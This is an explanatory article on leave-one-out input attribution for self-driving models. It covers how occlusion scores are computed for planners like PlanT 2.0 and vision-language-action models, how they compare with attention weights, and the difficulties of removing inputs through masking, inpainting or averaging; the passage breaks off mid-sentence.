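# Leave-one-out input attribution for driving models, and its limits when behaviour changes and effects unfold over time

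## Driving models and what it means to explain a decision

Leave-one-out attribution is a method for explaining what a self-driving car does. The car's software is a driving model, a learned system that maps information about the scene to a planned motion for the car. Researchers also call this model a policy or a planner, and they call the car it controls the ego vehicle. To apply the method, an engineer takes one moment of driving, hides one part of the model's input, such as a parked van, runs the model again and measures how much the planned motion changes. If the plan changes a lot, it depended on the van.

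Early self-driving cars had less need for such a method. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) traces the history. In 2005 STANLEY became the first vehicle to finish the 142-mile desert race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and two years later BOSS won DARPA's urban contest. Both ran on a chain of separate modules for sensing, forecasting, planning and control. Engineers could inspect what each module passed to the next, but errors also passed down the chain, and the hand-made designs coped badly with situations that nobody had foreseen. Neural networks, which Dean Pomerleau first applied to vision-based driving in 1988, replace much of that chain with a single function. Its parameters are learned from recordings of expert driving or through trial and error in a simulator, so engineers have no written rule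 to consult when they want to know why the model braked.

### What a driving model receives and returns

The model receives the scene either as camera images or as a list of objects that other software has detected. It also needs route information. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of how researchers test driving models, describes the two usual forms of this input as a command, such as "turn left", or a target point further along the route. Many models also receive the ego vehicle's speed and recent motion.

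The model outputs a short plan, often a set of waypoints, which are the positions the car should reach at fixed future times. Widely spaced waypoints therefore mean fast driving. Some models instead output a path, with points at fixed distances. A path doesn't specify how fast the car should go, so it must be paired with a target speed. Ordinary control software then turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

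A driving model replaces its plan frequently, so the car follows only the first part of each one. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to trajectory on a test car, which allows about ten plans a second, each covering more than six seconds. A question about why the car braked may therefore concern one plan or several dozen.

Two models at opposite ends of the range show what an engineer could hide. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, built a planner that takes no camera images at all. It drives in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, which supplies the exact position of everything on its list. The input consists of:

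- the objects nearby, up to 100 metres ahead and 50 metres behind: vehicles, emergency vehicles, pedestrians, construction-site obstacles, traffic lights and stop signs. Each object is one entry, made up of its class, a box with a position and a heading, and one number for its velocity. For lights and stop signs the box marks the line at which the car must stop;
- the route, as 20 points one metre apart;
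- the speed limit, as one of four values;
- a small map of the road layout and lane markings in a 64-metre square around the ego vehicle.

A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, processes these entries together. It learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by a rule-based program with full access to the simulator. It returns eight waypoints at quarter-second intervals, covering two seconds of driving, and a path of 20 points one metre apart. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed objects from this model's input one at a time and compared the resulting plans. They explain that the path determines the steering, while the distance between the third and fourth waypoints determines the planned speed. If those two waypoints are 2.5 metres apart, the planned speed is 2.5 metres per quarter-second, or 36 km/h.

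Gerstenecker and colleagues deliberately left the ego vehicle's own speed off the list because performance dropped when they added it in preliminary experiments. They attributed the drop to causal confusion. A model that learns by imitation can learn to continue whatever the car is already doing, because that is usually right in the recordings. Leaving the speed out also has a drawback. When the researchers raised the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. They think the speed limit had become a stand-in for the car's speed, with a higher limit implying a longer braking distance.

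The list also leaves out stationary pedestrians and all fences. As a result, the car repeatedly ran along a fence in one type of scenario. Hiding parts of the input cannot identify the fence as a cause of those collisions, because the fence was never in the input. This kind of attribution therefore misses cases where a bad plan results from missing information.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are at the other end of the range. They take images and text and produce actions, often with written reasoning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) has 34 billion parameters, compared with about 41 million for PlanT 2.0. In its standard set-up, it receives 24 images (four successive frames from each of six cameras), a text prompt and a record of the ego vehicle's recent positions and orientations. It returns 64 waypoints, one for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, and text that links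 the driving decision to its causes.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the Alpamayo design produces its reasoning and trajectory. A large vision-language network reads the images, motion history and prompt as a single sequence and writes the reasoning one piece at a time. A smaller network, the action expert, then refines random noise step by step into a trajectory. At every layer, it uses the internal state that the larger network built from the images as well as the reasoning.

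PlanT 2.0 represents a parked van as one entry in its input, which an engineer can delete. The VLA's input has no such entry. *Alpamayo-R1*, the earlier model in the series, divides an image of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 cells, and a van covers several cells, in several frames, possibly from more than one camera. The natural things to hide from a VLA are a region of an image, a whole camera, a past frame, the text or the motion history. The explanation will be in terms of whichever of these the engineer chooses to hide.

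When a driving model writes down its reasons, the text is another output alongside the trajectory, and training has to make the two agree. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a round of reinforcement learning raised the measured consistency between reasoning and action by 37%, so there was considerable room for improvement beforehand. NVIDIA presents the written reasoning as insight into why the model made a decision, but a sentence that mentions a pedestrian does not establish that the trajectory would have been different without the pedestrian. Finding that out requires hiding the pedestrian and running the model again.

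### Open loop and closed loop

A forward pass is one run of a model from input to output. For PlanT 2.0, this is a single run through a fairly small network. For a VLA, it also includes generating the reasoning and refining the trajectory. Because the trajectory starts from random noise, two forward passes on identical input can produce slightly different plans.

Suppose an engineer has a recording in which a van brakes and the human driver following it brakes too. The engineer feeds the recording to a driving model moment by moment and compares each plan with what the human did. This test is open loop, which means the model's plans are logged but do not move the car. If the model fails to plan any braking, that counts as an error, but the next images still come from a car that slowed down in time.

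In closed loop, the output moves the car. The same failure now brings the car closer to the van, so the van fills more of the next image and the next forward pass starts from that worse position. A rollout is one closed-loop run from a starting state to an end, which may be arrival, a crash or a time limit.

An open-loop replay also may not show how other road users would react. In NVIDIA's example, the ego vehicle changes lanes, but the car in the neighbouring lane may continue along its recorded track as if the ego vehicle had not moved over. NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim closes the loop by repeatedly rendering camera images, passing them to the model and applying the action it returns. If the simulator also includes reactive traffic, the neighbouring car can respond to the lane change.

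Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree badly. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which the ego vehicle's own state was enough to account for most of the open-loop score, so a planner could score well mainly by extending the car's present motion. It also cites tests in which planners with strong open-loop results still collided once other traffic interacted with them. Closed-loop testing is more faithful to real driving, but a mistake on a real road can kill someone, so researchers do it almost entirely in simulation.

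Basic leave-one-out attribution is open-loop because it compares two forward passes on the same moment, without the car moving between them.

### What "why did the car do that?" can mean

Zablocki and colleagues adopt an account by Doshi-Velez and Kortz in which an explanation should do at least one of three things: name the factors that mattered most, establish whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or explain why a system treated two similar-looking cases differently. This standard is sensible, but it doesn't specify what counts as a factor or exactly what the factor is supposed to explain. People who ask why a driving model made a decision may want to know quite different things.

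**Which inputs changed the action?** Leave-one-out attribution answers this question for a fixed trained model and moment by testing whether the plan would have been different with some part of the input missing. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a scene with a construction site blocking the lane. PlanT 2.0 normally plans a path around such a site, but when they deleted the traffic cones and kept the large warning sign in front of them, the model planned straight ahead. The plan to swerve therefore depended on the cones, which is disturbing in a driving model but is the right answer to the question.

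**Which inputs did the car need in order to drive well?** The answer includes the warning sign, even though the model did not use it. An input can also change the action without affecting how the drive turns out. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe a car that navigates by road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but turning left would have led to the same destination over the same distance. The sign explains the turn but has no influence on the length of the trip. They call the turn behaviour and the distance an outcome, and they argue that earlier work on explaining reinforcement learning systems often confused the two.

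One way to explain a driving model's behaviour is to identify the training data that led to it. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) does this for a very simple driving agent in CARLA. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent reduces its situation to seven coarse readings, such as its speed, its position in the lane and the gap to an object. It then looks up in a table which of nine combinations of steering and pedals has the highest estimated value. *D'BEAST* logs every update to that table during training, so it can replay the whole log with chosen updates left out.

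In one situation the agent steered left and braked when it could have gone straight with the throttle on. Irfan and colleagues traced the choice to training episode 435, in which going straight from the same state had taken the car off the road. That one experience cut the estimated value of going straight from 41.65 to 32.53. Steering left and braking led by 6.14 with the experience in the log, but going straight led by 1.49 when it was removed. The researchers examined 47 decisions this way, and a single bad experience was enough to account for 25 of them. An engineer who asked about inputs instead would learn which of the seven readings mattered, perhaps the lane position. Both answers would be correct, and neither could replace the other. An engineer debugging a plan may be content with the inputs. After a crash, courts and regulators may want the training history too, and Zablocki and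 colleagues list training data among the things these bodies could request.

The term "leave-one-out" can be confusing because it can refer to removing either inputs or training examples. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish attribution to input features, to training data and to components inside the network, such as single neurons. Their survey uses "leave-one-out" for training data, where it means deleting one training example, retraining the model on the rest and comparing the results. It calls the input version occlusion, among other names, after an early method that covered parts of an image with grey squares.

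The two procedures follow the same logic but require very different amounts of computation. Retraining a large model without each example in turn is usually infeasible. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives this as the reason researchers instead estimate the effect by calculating how the trained model would shift if one example counted slightly more. Leave-one-out input attribution requires no training, only one more forward pass for each hidden part of the input.

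## The leave-one-out score and how it is computed

A leave-one-out score is the distance between two plans. Write $f$ for the driving model, $x$ for its full input at one moment, and $x_{-i}$ for the same input with unit $i$ hidden. The score of unit $i$ is

$$s_i = d\big(f(x),\ f(x_{-i})\big)$$

where $d$ is some measure of how far apart two outputs are. A score of zero means the model plans exactly the same motion with or without the unit. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, define the score in nearly this form and call it the plan's reliance on an object.

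To compute it, an engineer does the following:

1. Divide the input into units, for example one per object.
2. Run the model on the full input and keep the plan.
3. Hide one unit, leave everything else as it was, and run the model again.
4. Measure the distance between the new plan and the one from step 2.
5. Put the unit back and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next unit.
6. Rank the units by their scores.

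Because of step 5, every comparison is with the full input, so the order in which the engineer tests the units doesn't matter. A scene with 20 units takes 21 forward passes, which require very little compute for a small planner but a substantial amount for a large one.

The formula doesn't fix the units or the distance, and changing either can change which object ranks highest. The score also depends on what the model receives in place of the hidden unit, which is a separate problem.

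### From image classifiers to steering

The method was used on image classifiers before it was used on driving models. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a classifier recognises an object or guesses from its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded, at each position, the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Plotting those probabilities over the photograph gives an occlusion map. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, when the square covered the dog's face but left the ball visible, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball".

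Another of their photographs shows a car with lettering on it. The lettering produced the strongest response in one of the network's upper layers, but covering a wheel worsened the network's answer the most. So a part of an image can cause a lot of activity inside a network without affecting the output much.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, found the same gap in a driving model. Their network used video from one front camera to predict how sharply to turn. Its attention layer gave each part of the image a weight and scaled that part's contribution by that weight. Displaying the weights as a heat map produces a plausible picture of what the network uses. To check this picture, Kim and Canny grouped the highlighted points into blobs, set the pixels inside one blob to zero, ran the network again, and kept the blob only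 if the steering prediction got worse.

On a public dataset from the company Comma.ai, 62% of the blobs turned out to be spurious, as did 58% on a second set of highway recordings. Kim and Canny think attention has to work this way. Road signs often stand at the roadside, so an attention layer must let through the bushes there before the rest of the network can establish that they aren't signs.

Their test is similar to the leave-one-out score, but it measured the model's error against what the human driver did. The formula above instead compares the model's outputs with and without part of the input. If hiding a blob moved the steering from slightly too far left to equally far right, the error would stay the same even though the output had changed.

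### Choosing the units

With PlanT 2.0, the natural units to leave out are the objects on its list. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) also scored objects, but for Alpamayo 1, a VLA. They took 210 street scenes from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and ran an object detector on the front-camera image of each. For each detected object, they made a copy of the image with that object painted out, which gave 3,062 edited images. This procedure can identify a bus or a traffic light as an influence, but not something the detector did not outline, such as a shadow on the road.

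*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) avoids the detector by dividing the images from several cameras into regions, and measures how far the planned trajectory moves when a set of these regions is hidden from the model. The regions cover everything in view, including shadows and kerbs, but one region may contain half a van and a piece of pavement, so its score reflects both. If the regions are very small, a van might fill six of them. Hiding one leaves the van visible in the other five, so all six may get low scores even if the van affects the plan.

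An object can also be hidden further inside the model. Guo and colleagues did this with SparseDrive, a planner that first converts six camera images into a set of detected objects and then plans from the 50 it is most confident about. They set the internal features of one object to zero and reran only the planning stage, reusing the output of the earlier stages. This is fast and requires no image editing, but the score covers only the planning stage. The earlier stages have already processed the images with the object in them, so traces of it may survive in the features of neighbouring objects.

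Units can also be much larger than objects. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a model for CARLA that combines a bird's-eye view, computed from cameras and a laser scanner, with separate inputs for the route, the traffic lights, the obstacles and so on. They set each of these inputs to zero in turn and let the model drive. They measured the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. The model scored 95.30 with all inputs present, 20.64 without the route and 49.74 without the traffic lights.

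The model still scored 94.86 when Li and colleagues hid its list of obstacles, but the bird's-eye view still showed it what was on the road. Setting that view to zero lowered the score to 51.66. The experiment therefore shows that the model can do without the list, but it doesn't support Li and colleagues' broader conclusion that obstacles hardly matter for planning. Such overlap between inputs is one of the method's main weaknesses.

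### Choosing the distance

The effect of the distance is easiest to see in an example. The scene and all its figures are invented. The ego vehicle is behind a slow lorry on a road with a passing lane. There is a car some distance away in the passing lane, a van parked at the side of the road, and a sign announcing a closed lane. With the full input, the model plans to stay in its lane at 6 m/s. The engineer then hides the four objects one at a time:

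| Hidden object | Planned speed | Change in speed | Average shift of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lorry | 10 m/s | 4 m/s | 0 m |
| Distant car | 7 m/s | 1 m/s | 2.4 m |
| Parked van | 6 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| Lane-closed sign | 6.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0 m |

Without the lorry, the model speeds up in its own lane. Without the distant car, it pulls out to overtake.

The lorry ranks first by a wide margin when the engineer compares speeds, but it has no influence when the engineer compares paths, where the distant car ranks first. Neither ranking is wrong. The path in a model like PlanT 2.0 carries no information about speed, so a path distance cannot measure the influence of an object that only slows the car down.

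Many models return a single trajectory of timed waypoints, so one distance can capture changes in both speed and direction. This is usually the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points of the plans made with and without the object. Panda and colleagues ranked objects by an average of this kind and broke ties using the distance between the two end points. In their data, a quarter of the cars scored below 0.054 metres, and the highest-scoring car scored 7.782 metres.

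A trajectory distance has its own bias towards objects that affect speed, because differences in speed build up along the plan. Suppose the invented model returned eight positions a quarter of a second apart, and the car moved at a steady 6 m/s in one plan and 10 m/s in the other. The first positions would be one metre apart and the last eight metres apart, for an average of 4.5 metres. Over the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo 2 Super plans ahead, the end points would be 25.6 metres apart. A lane change, by contrast, moves each position sideways by at most one lane width, perhaps 3.5 metres. The bias grows with the length of the plan, so scores from models with different planning horizons are not comparable.

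Some models assign probabilities to actions, which allows a finer comparison. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which deals with language-model agents and not with cars, defines the leave-one-out score as a drop in log-probability. In simplified form, for a single action $a$, it is

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x_{-i})$$

For behaviour that consists of several pieces of text, the paper averages the score over the pieces. Suppose hiding a pedestrian lowers the probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.6. Braking is still the most likely action, so comparing the chosen actions would give a score of zero, but the log-probability score is about 0.41. The score is negative if hiding a unit makes braking more likely, which means that the unit had been lowering the probability of braking. Distances between plans are never negative, so the lorry's 4 m/s would be the same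 whether the lorry had slowed the car down or made it accelerate. It helps to keep the plans next to the scores to show which happened.

*Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025) compares models' written answers to questions about a traffic scene, using either a language model's numerical representation of their meaning or the overlap in their wording. When a model outputs only text, comparing text is the only option. When a VLA also returns a trajectory, comparing text is a poor substitute for comparing trajectories. Panda and colleagues decided against it because a trajectory can shift while the description stays the same. For example, a car may pass a cyclist with half a metre less room and still be described as "overtaking the cyclist".

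### How large a change has to be

In the invented scene, hiding the sign changed the planned speed by 0.1 m/s. To judge whether this means the model uses the sign, it would help to know the noise floor, which is how much the plan varies when nothing in the scene has changed. A fixed network gives the same output whenever it receives the same numbers, but PlanT 2.0 still has a noise floor because its plan can change with the order of its input list.

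A transformer on its own treats its entries as an unordered collection. PlanT 2.0 adds an absolute positional embedding to each entry, which depends on the entry's place in the list. If the lorry and the van swap places in the list, each gets the other's embedding. This changes the network's input and therefore the plan, usually slightly, even though the scene is the same. Leave-one-out attribution is affected because deleting an entry moves every later entry up one place. Some of the change in the plan may then come from this shift in positions rather than from the removal of the object.

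Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran simulations to find out how large the effect of order is. In 99% of cases, the planned speed changed by no more than 2.0 m/s and the path by no more than 1.5 metres of ADE. They used these two figures as units of measurement and defined the relevance of object $o$ as

$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

where $\Delta v_o$ is the change in planned speed when the object is missing, and $\mathrm{ADE}_o$ is the average shift of the path. An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1, meaning that its removal changes the speed or the path by more than the noise floor.

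Dividing by the noise floor also makes effects in metres per second comparable with effects in metres. In the invented scene, the lorry scores 4 / 2.0 = 2.0. The distant car scores 0.5 for speed and 1.6 for the path, and its relevance is the larger of the two, 1.6. The van scores 0 and the sign scores 0.05. The lorry and the distant car are relevant, while the sign's apparent effect is far too small to distinguish from noise.

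The ranking here depends on the choice to take the larger of the two ratios. If the engineer added them instead, the distant car would score 2.1 and rank above the lorry. The scores are also not shares of a total, so 2.0 and 1.6 do not mean that the lorry accounts for 56% of the plan.

The noise floor of PlanT 2.0 is high. Its speed threshold is 2.0 m/s (7.2 km/h), so an object that slows the car by 6 km/h counts as irrelevant, although a passenger would notice the difference. Noise can also push an object without any influence past the threshold. If deleting such an object disturbs the plan about as much as reshuffling the list does, the chance of this is up to 2%, 1% for speed and 1% for the path. In a scene with 20 such objects, that is up to 0.4 false positives on average. Averaging the plans over several random orders of the list could reduce the noise, but would require more forward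 passes.

In Alpamayo 1, the noise comes from the random numbers that each trajectory starts from. To reduce it, Panda and colleagues drew several trajectories for each image and compared the averages. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and the rankings hardly agreed. Only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank within their scene, and 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there.

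Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model rarely relies on a single object. They may be right, but the ranks would also be unstable if many of the scores were mostly noise. Running the unedited image under different seeds and measuring how far apart the plans are could separate the two explanations, and would give Alpamayo 1 a noise floor like the one for PlanT 2.0. Panda and colleagues trust their averages over classes of object, not the scores of individual objects. That seems the right way to use these results, and it means that one run is not enough to explain why the model braked in a particular scene.

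Guo and colleagues instead divide each score by the largest score in the scene. The top object then always gets a 1, even if hiding it moves the plan by only two centimetres. This works for ranking objects within a scene, but a scene where no object matters can look the same as one where a single object determines the plan.

### Attention as a rival measure

Attention weights are an attractive alternative to leave-one-out attribution because the forward pass that produces the plan already computes them. In a transformer, they control how much information flows from each entry to each of the others, so it is natural to assume that the objects with the largest weights shape the plan.

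The strongest evidence for this assumption came from the first version of PlanT (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022). The planner selected the vehicle with the highest total attention as the most important in the scene. A rule-based expert program then drove the car while checking for collisions with that vehicle only. If attention picked the right vehicle at each moment, the expert would drive nearly as well as it did with all vehicles in view. It reached 96.82% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.13% when it could see only the nearest vehicle.

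Renz and colleagues also tried a version of leave-one-out. They removed one vehicle at a time and ranked the vehicles by how much the waypoints changed, which gave 82.83%. The attention-based ranking scored higher, but the gap may reflect the planners rather than the methods. The attention weights came from PlanT, while the removal scores came from PlanCNN, a weaker planner that has no attention and receives the scene as an image.

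A larger problem is that the test depends on how the expert drives. A ranking scores well if it identifies the vehicle that a good driver has to watch, but the test doesn't measure whether PlanT's own plan would change without that vehicle.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez checked it directly on PlanT 2.0. They generated more than 80,000 scenes in two CARLA towns, with a separate traffic simulator moving the other vehicles. In every scene they removed each object in turn, calculated its relevance with the formula above, and compared the result with three ways of condensing the model's attention weights (eight layers with eight sets of weights each) into one number per object:

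- **Last** averages the weights in the final layer and ignores the other seven.
- **Sum** adds up the weights from all layers. Renz and colleagues used this method.
- **Rollout** multiplies the layers' weights together to follow information from the input to the output, with a correction for information that bypasses the attention step.

All three count only attention from the outputs that control the car, which are the path points and the two waypoints that set the speed.

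An attention score has no natural threshold for relevance, so Lusvarghi and Gozalvez looked for a sudden drop. They sorted the objects from highest to lowest score and went down the list until one score exceeded the next by more than a chosen factor. They counted every object above the drop as relevant. With scores of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.10 and a factor of 1.1, the drop comes after the second object, so the first two count as relevant.

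They reported recall, the share of truly relevant objects that attention marks, and precision, the share of marked objects that are truly relevant. Last had the lowest recall and the lowest precision at every setting. Sum found more of the relevant objects than Rollout but raised more false alarms. Sum is the method for which they give a breakdown by type of road. The recall figures below use a factor of 1.1, at which recall was highest, and the precision figures use a factor of 2.0, at which precision was highest:

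| Measure | Straight road, one lane | Straight road, several lanes | Intersection, one lane | Intersection, several lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object marked | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects marked | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

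No single setting achieves both sets of figures, so the table flatters attention.

The 98.3% comes from the easiest case, a straight road with one lane in each direction, where usually only the vehicle ahead can matter. Attention tends to mark that vehicle whether or not it matters. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this tendency comes from the training data, because PlanT 2.0 learned to imitate a rule-based program that sets its speed by the vehicle in front. The tendency also explains the low precision on the same roads, because a vehicle ahead that is driving at the ego vehicle's target speed gets a lot of attention even though removing it would not change the plan.

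In scenes with two relevant objects, recall falls to about 48% on every type of road that has such scenes, which is close to what would result if attention nearly always found one object and missed the other. In one published example, two slow vehicles block both lanes and force the ego vehicle to brake, but attention marks only the one in the ego vehicle's own lane. In another, more worrying for a safety engineer, attention misses a vehicle crossing the ego vehicle's path at an intersection and marks a different vehicle that is directly ahead and already leaving.

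Even when attention finds every relevant object, it separates them from the irrelevant ones less clearly than leave-one-out relevance does. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez took the scenes in which all three methods found every relevant object and divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant ones. The 95th percentile of this ratio was about ten times larger for leave-one-out relevance than for attention.

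The low recall is stronger evidence against attention than the low precision, because the objects that attention missed had changed the plan by more than the noise floor. An object that changes the planned speed by 1.5 m/s counts as irrelevant in this study, so some of the false alarms may be objects with a real but modest effect. The comparison also treats leave-one-out relevance as the truth, but two objects can each hide the other's effect, and both then score zero. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) abandons removal for this reason.

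Kim and Canny's approach uses attention to select candidates and masking to test them, which saves forward passes. It can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover an object that attention did not select. For PlanT 2.0 that would often mean missing one of two relevant vehicles, so an engineer who wants a complete list has to hide every object in turn.

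## What it means to leave an input out

The leave-one-out score requires a plan made with unit $i$ hidden, but there is more than one way to hide a unit. A network built for six camera images cannot run on an image with a hole in it, so an engineer who hides a van must replace it with something, and the score depends partly on the replacement.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) classified the ways of removing an input from a machine-learning model. They showed that 26 published explanation methods, including the occlusion maps of Zeiler and Fergus, all work by simulating the absence of inputs. They also required, as a minimum, that a hidden input's original value have no effect on the output. Blurring fails this condition because a blurred image still depends on the original pixels. It works worst on large, smooth objects, so a blurred lorry is still a lorry-sized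 patch in the same place.

A replacement that meets the condition can still give a misleading result. A network returns an output for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, so the plan may change because the edited scene is strange, even if the van had no effect on the original plan.

### Deleting an object from a list

Planners that take a list of objects may have the same problem. An engineer can delete an entry without leaving a patch behind, but the remaining scene is emptier and may be rare in the training data.

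Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, tested this on models that predict the path of a Waymo self-driving car from a map and a list of surrounding road users. Five people watched each recording and marked every road user that might have influenced the car. On average, only 13% of road users were marked by at least one person. The researchers then deleted the road users nobody had marked, which should have made no difference to where the car would go. The prediction error nevertheless changed, up or down, by an average of 25% to 38%, depending on the model. In one model, the predictions improved in 43% of scenes.

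The disturbance grew with the number of deletions. Averaged over the models, deleting every irrelevant road user changed the error by 0.131 metres, almost as much as deleting every relevant one (0.145 metres). When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as the scene had relevant ones, the change was 0.051 metres. The disturbance is therefore probably smaller for leave-one-out attribution, which deletes a single entry at a time, than for methods that start from an empty scene.

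Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons for the sensitivity, including that scenes with few road users may be rare in the training data. They also suggest that the models seem to infer where the road is from the cars on it, even though they receive a map, since some predictions broke the rules of the road after the deletions. If so, a parked car's score would reflect a real dependence, but an engineer could easily conclude that the model was reacting to the car as an obstacle when it was using the car to locate the road.

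### Covering pixels and inserting averages

With images, the simplest replacement is a patch of one colour. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how black patches affect image classifiers. One classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image and cannot skip part of it. When they blacked out random squares in a photograph of a flatworm, the network's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle". Across many images, its predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, that resemble the pattern of black squares more than anything in the photographs.

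A similar mistake with a driving model could make the score too low or too high. If the engineer covers a pedestrian on the road with a black rectangle that resembles an obstacle, the model may keep braking, and the pedestrian's score will be close to zero. If the rectangle resembles nothing in particular but disrupts the network, the planned path may swerve, and the score will be too high.

The choice of fill colour also affects the explanation. Jain and colleagues tested eight colours with LIME, a method that hides many combinations of image regions and estimates each region's influence from the results. For the ResNet, the regions ranked highest under one colour agreed with those under another barely more than random selections would.

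The shape of the patch also matters. A grey patch cut exactly along a pedestrian's outline still shows the pedestrian's shape. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns for this kind of reason that a fixed value does not necessarily remove information. Covering the whole rectangle around the pedestrian hides the outline but may also cover part of a neighbouring cyclist. *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* compared both options with a compromise that covers the rectangle and then restores any neighbours inside it. It measured how often each option gave the highest score to the object that human annotators had written a question about. With GPT-4o on traffic images, the outline achieved 59.2%, the rectangle 55.7% and the compromise 63.8%. The model, images and scoring method were the same each time, so the eight-point range came from the shape of the patch.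 With a Llama model, the outline did as well as the compromise.

Replacing an input with its average value can be just as odd as replacing it with black or grey. If half the pedestrians in a dataset are on the left pavement and half are on the right, their average position is in the middle of the road. Covert and colleagues show that for an average to be a fair stand-in, the inputs must be independent of one another and the model must respond to them linearly. A neural planner in traffic meets neither condition.

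Their preferred alternative is to average the model's outputs instead of its inputs. Write $x_S$ for the part of the input that stays. The output without the rest is then

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

which means running the model on everything that could plausibly fill the gap, given the rest of the scene, and averaging the results. Covert and colleagues prove that, for models that estimate probabilities or expected values, this is the only way to leave inputs out that obeys the laws of probability for a given distribution of data.

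Averaging over what a hidden input might have contained measures something different from deleting the input. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the edge of a zebra crossing, and 30% of similar scenes have somebody there. The model plans 2 m/s with a pedestrian and 10 m/s without one. If an engineer covers that spot, the average plan is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 m/s, so the pedestrian's score is 7.6 − 2 = 5.6 m/s. If the engineer deletes the pedestrian instead, the score is 10 − 2 = 8 m/s. The first score compares the plan with what the model would do if it had no information about the spot. The second compares it with what the model would do if the spot were known to be empty, which is usually what people mean when they ask whether the car braked for the pedestrian.

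### Repainting the scene

An engineer has to paint plausible background over the pedestrian to show a camera-based model an empty crossing. This leaves subtler traces than a grey patch would, but the pedestrian's shadow may remain on the road, and a removed vehicle may leave a reflection or the red glare of its tail lights.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate the results of three object-removal programs on a five-point scale. ObjectClear, which can also erase shadows, reflections and glare outside the object's outline, averaged 4.61, while the other two averaged 3.40 and 3.65. Even with ObjectClear, the researchers checked the outlines by hand and discarded edits that left visible evidence of the object. Removing an object from a VLA's input also means painting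 it out of every past frame and every camera view that shows it. For Alpamayo 1.5, removing 157 objects took 1,332 separate outlines.

Lidar needs a different edit because it measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points where the pulses hit something. An engineer can delete a pedestrian's points, but this leaves a gap where an empty road would have returned points, because the pulses that hit the pedestrian never reached the road behind. If the model also uses cameras, the engineer has to edit both inputs to keep them consistent.

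A simulator avoids these traces because it can render the scene again without the object. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, built pairs of CARLA scenes with the same place, rendering and car motion, differing only in whether a stationary obstacle was present. However, the model then has to drive on simulated images, which may themselves be unfamiliar to a model trained on real roads.

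### What it costs to make gaps familiar

An alternative to better editing is to train a model on inputs with gaps. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. This cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained from scratch on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the useful information. The original network failed mainly because it had never learned to deal with such images.

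Hooker and colleagues compared explanation methods by removing the pixels that each method ranked highest and training a new network on the modified images. The better the method, the more accuracy should drop. They generated 540 modified image datasets and repeated each training run five times. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that this comparison persistently favours blurry explanations. A more basic problem is that the retrained network is a different model, so its behaviour isn't evidence of why a particular car running the original one braked.

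Covert and colleagues describe several other ways to approximate their formula, each with a price:

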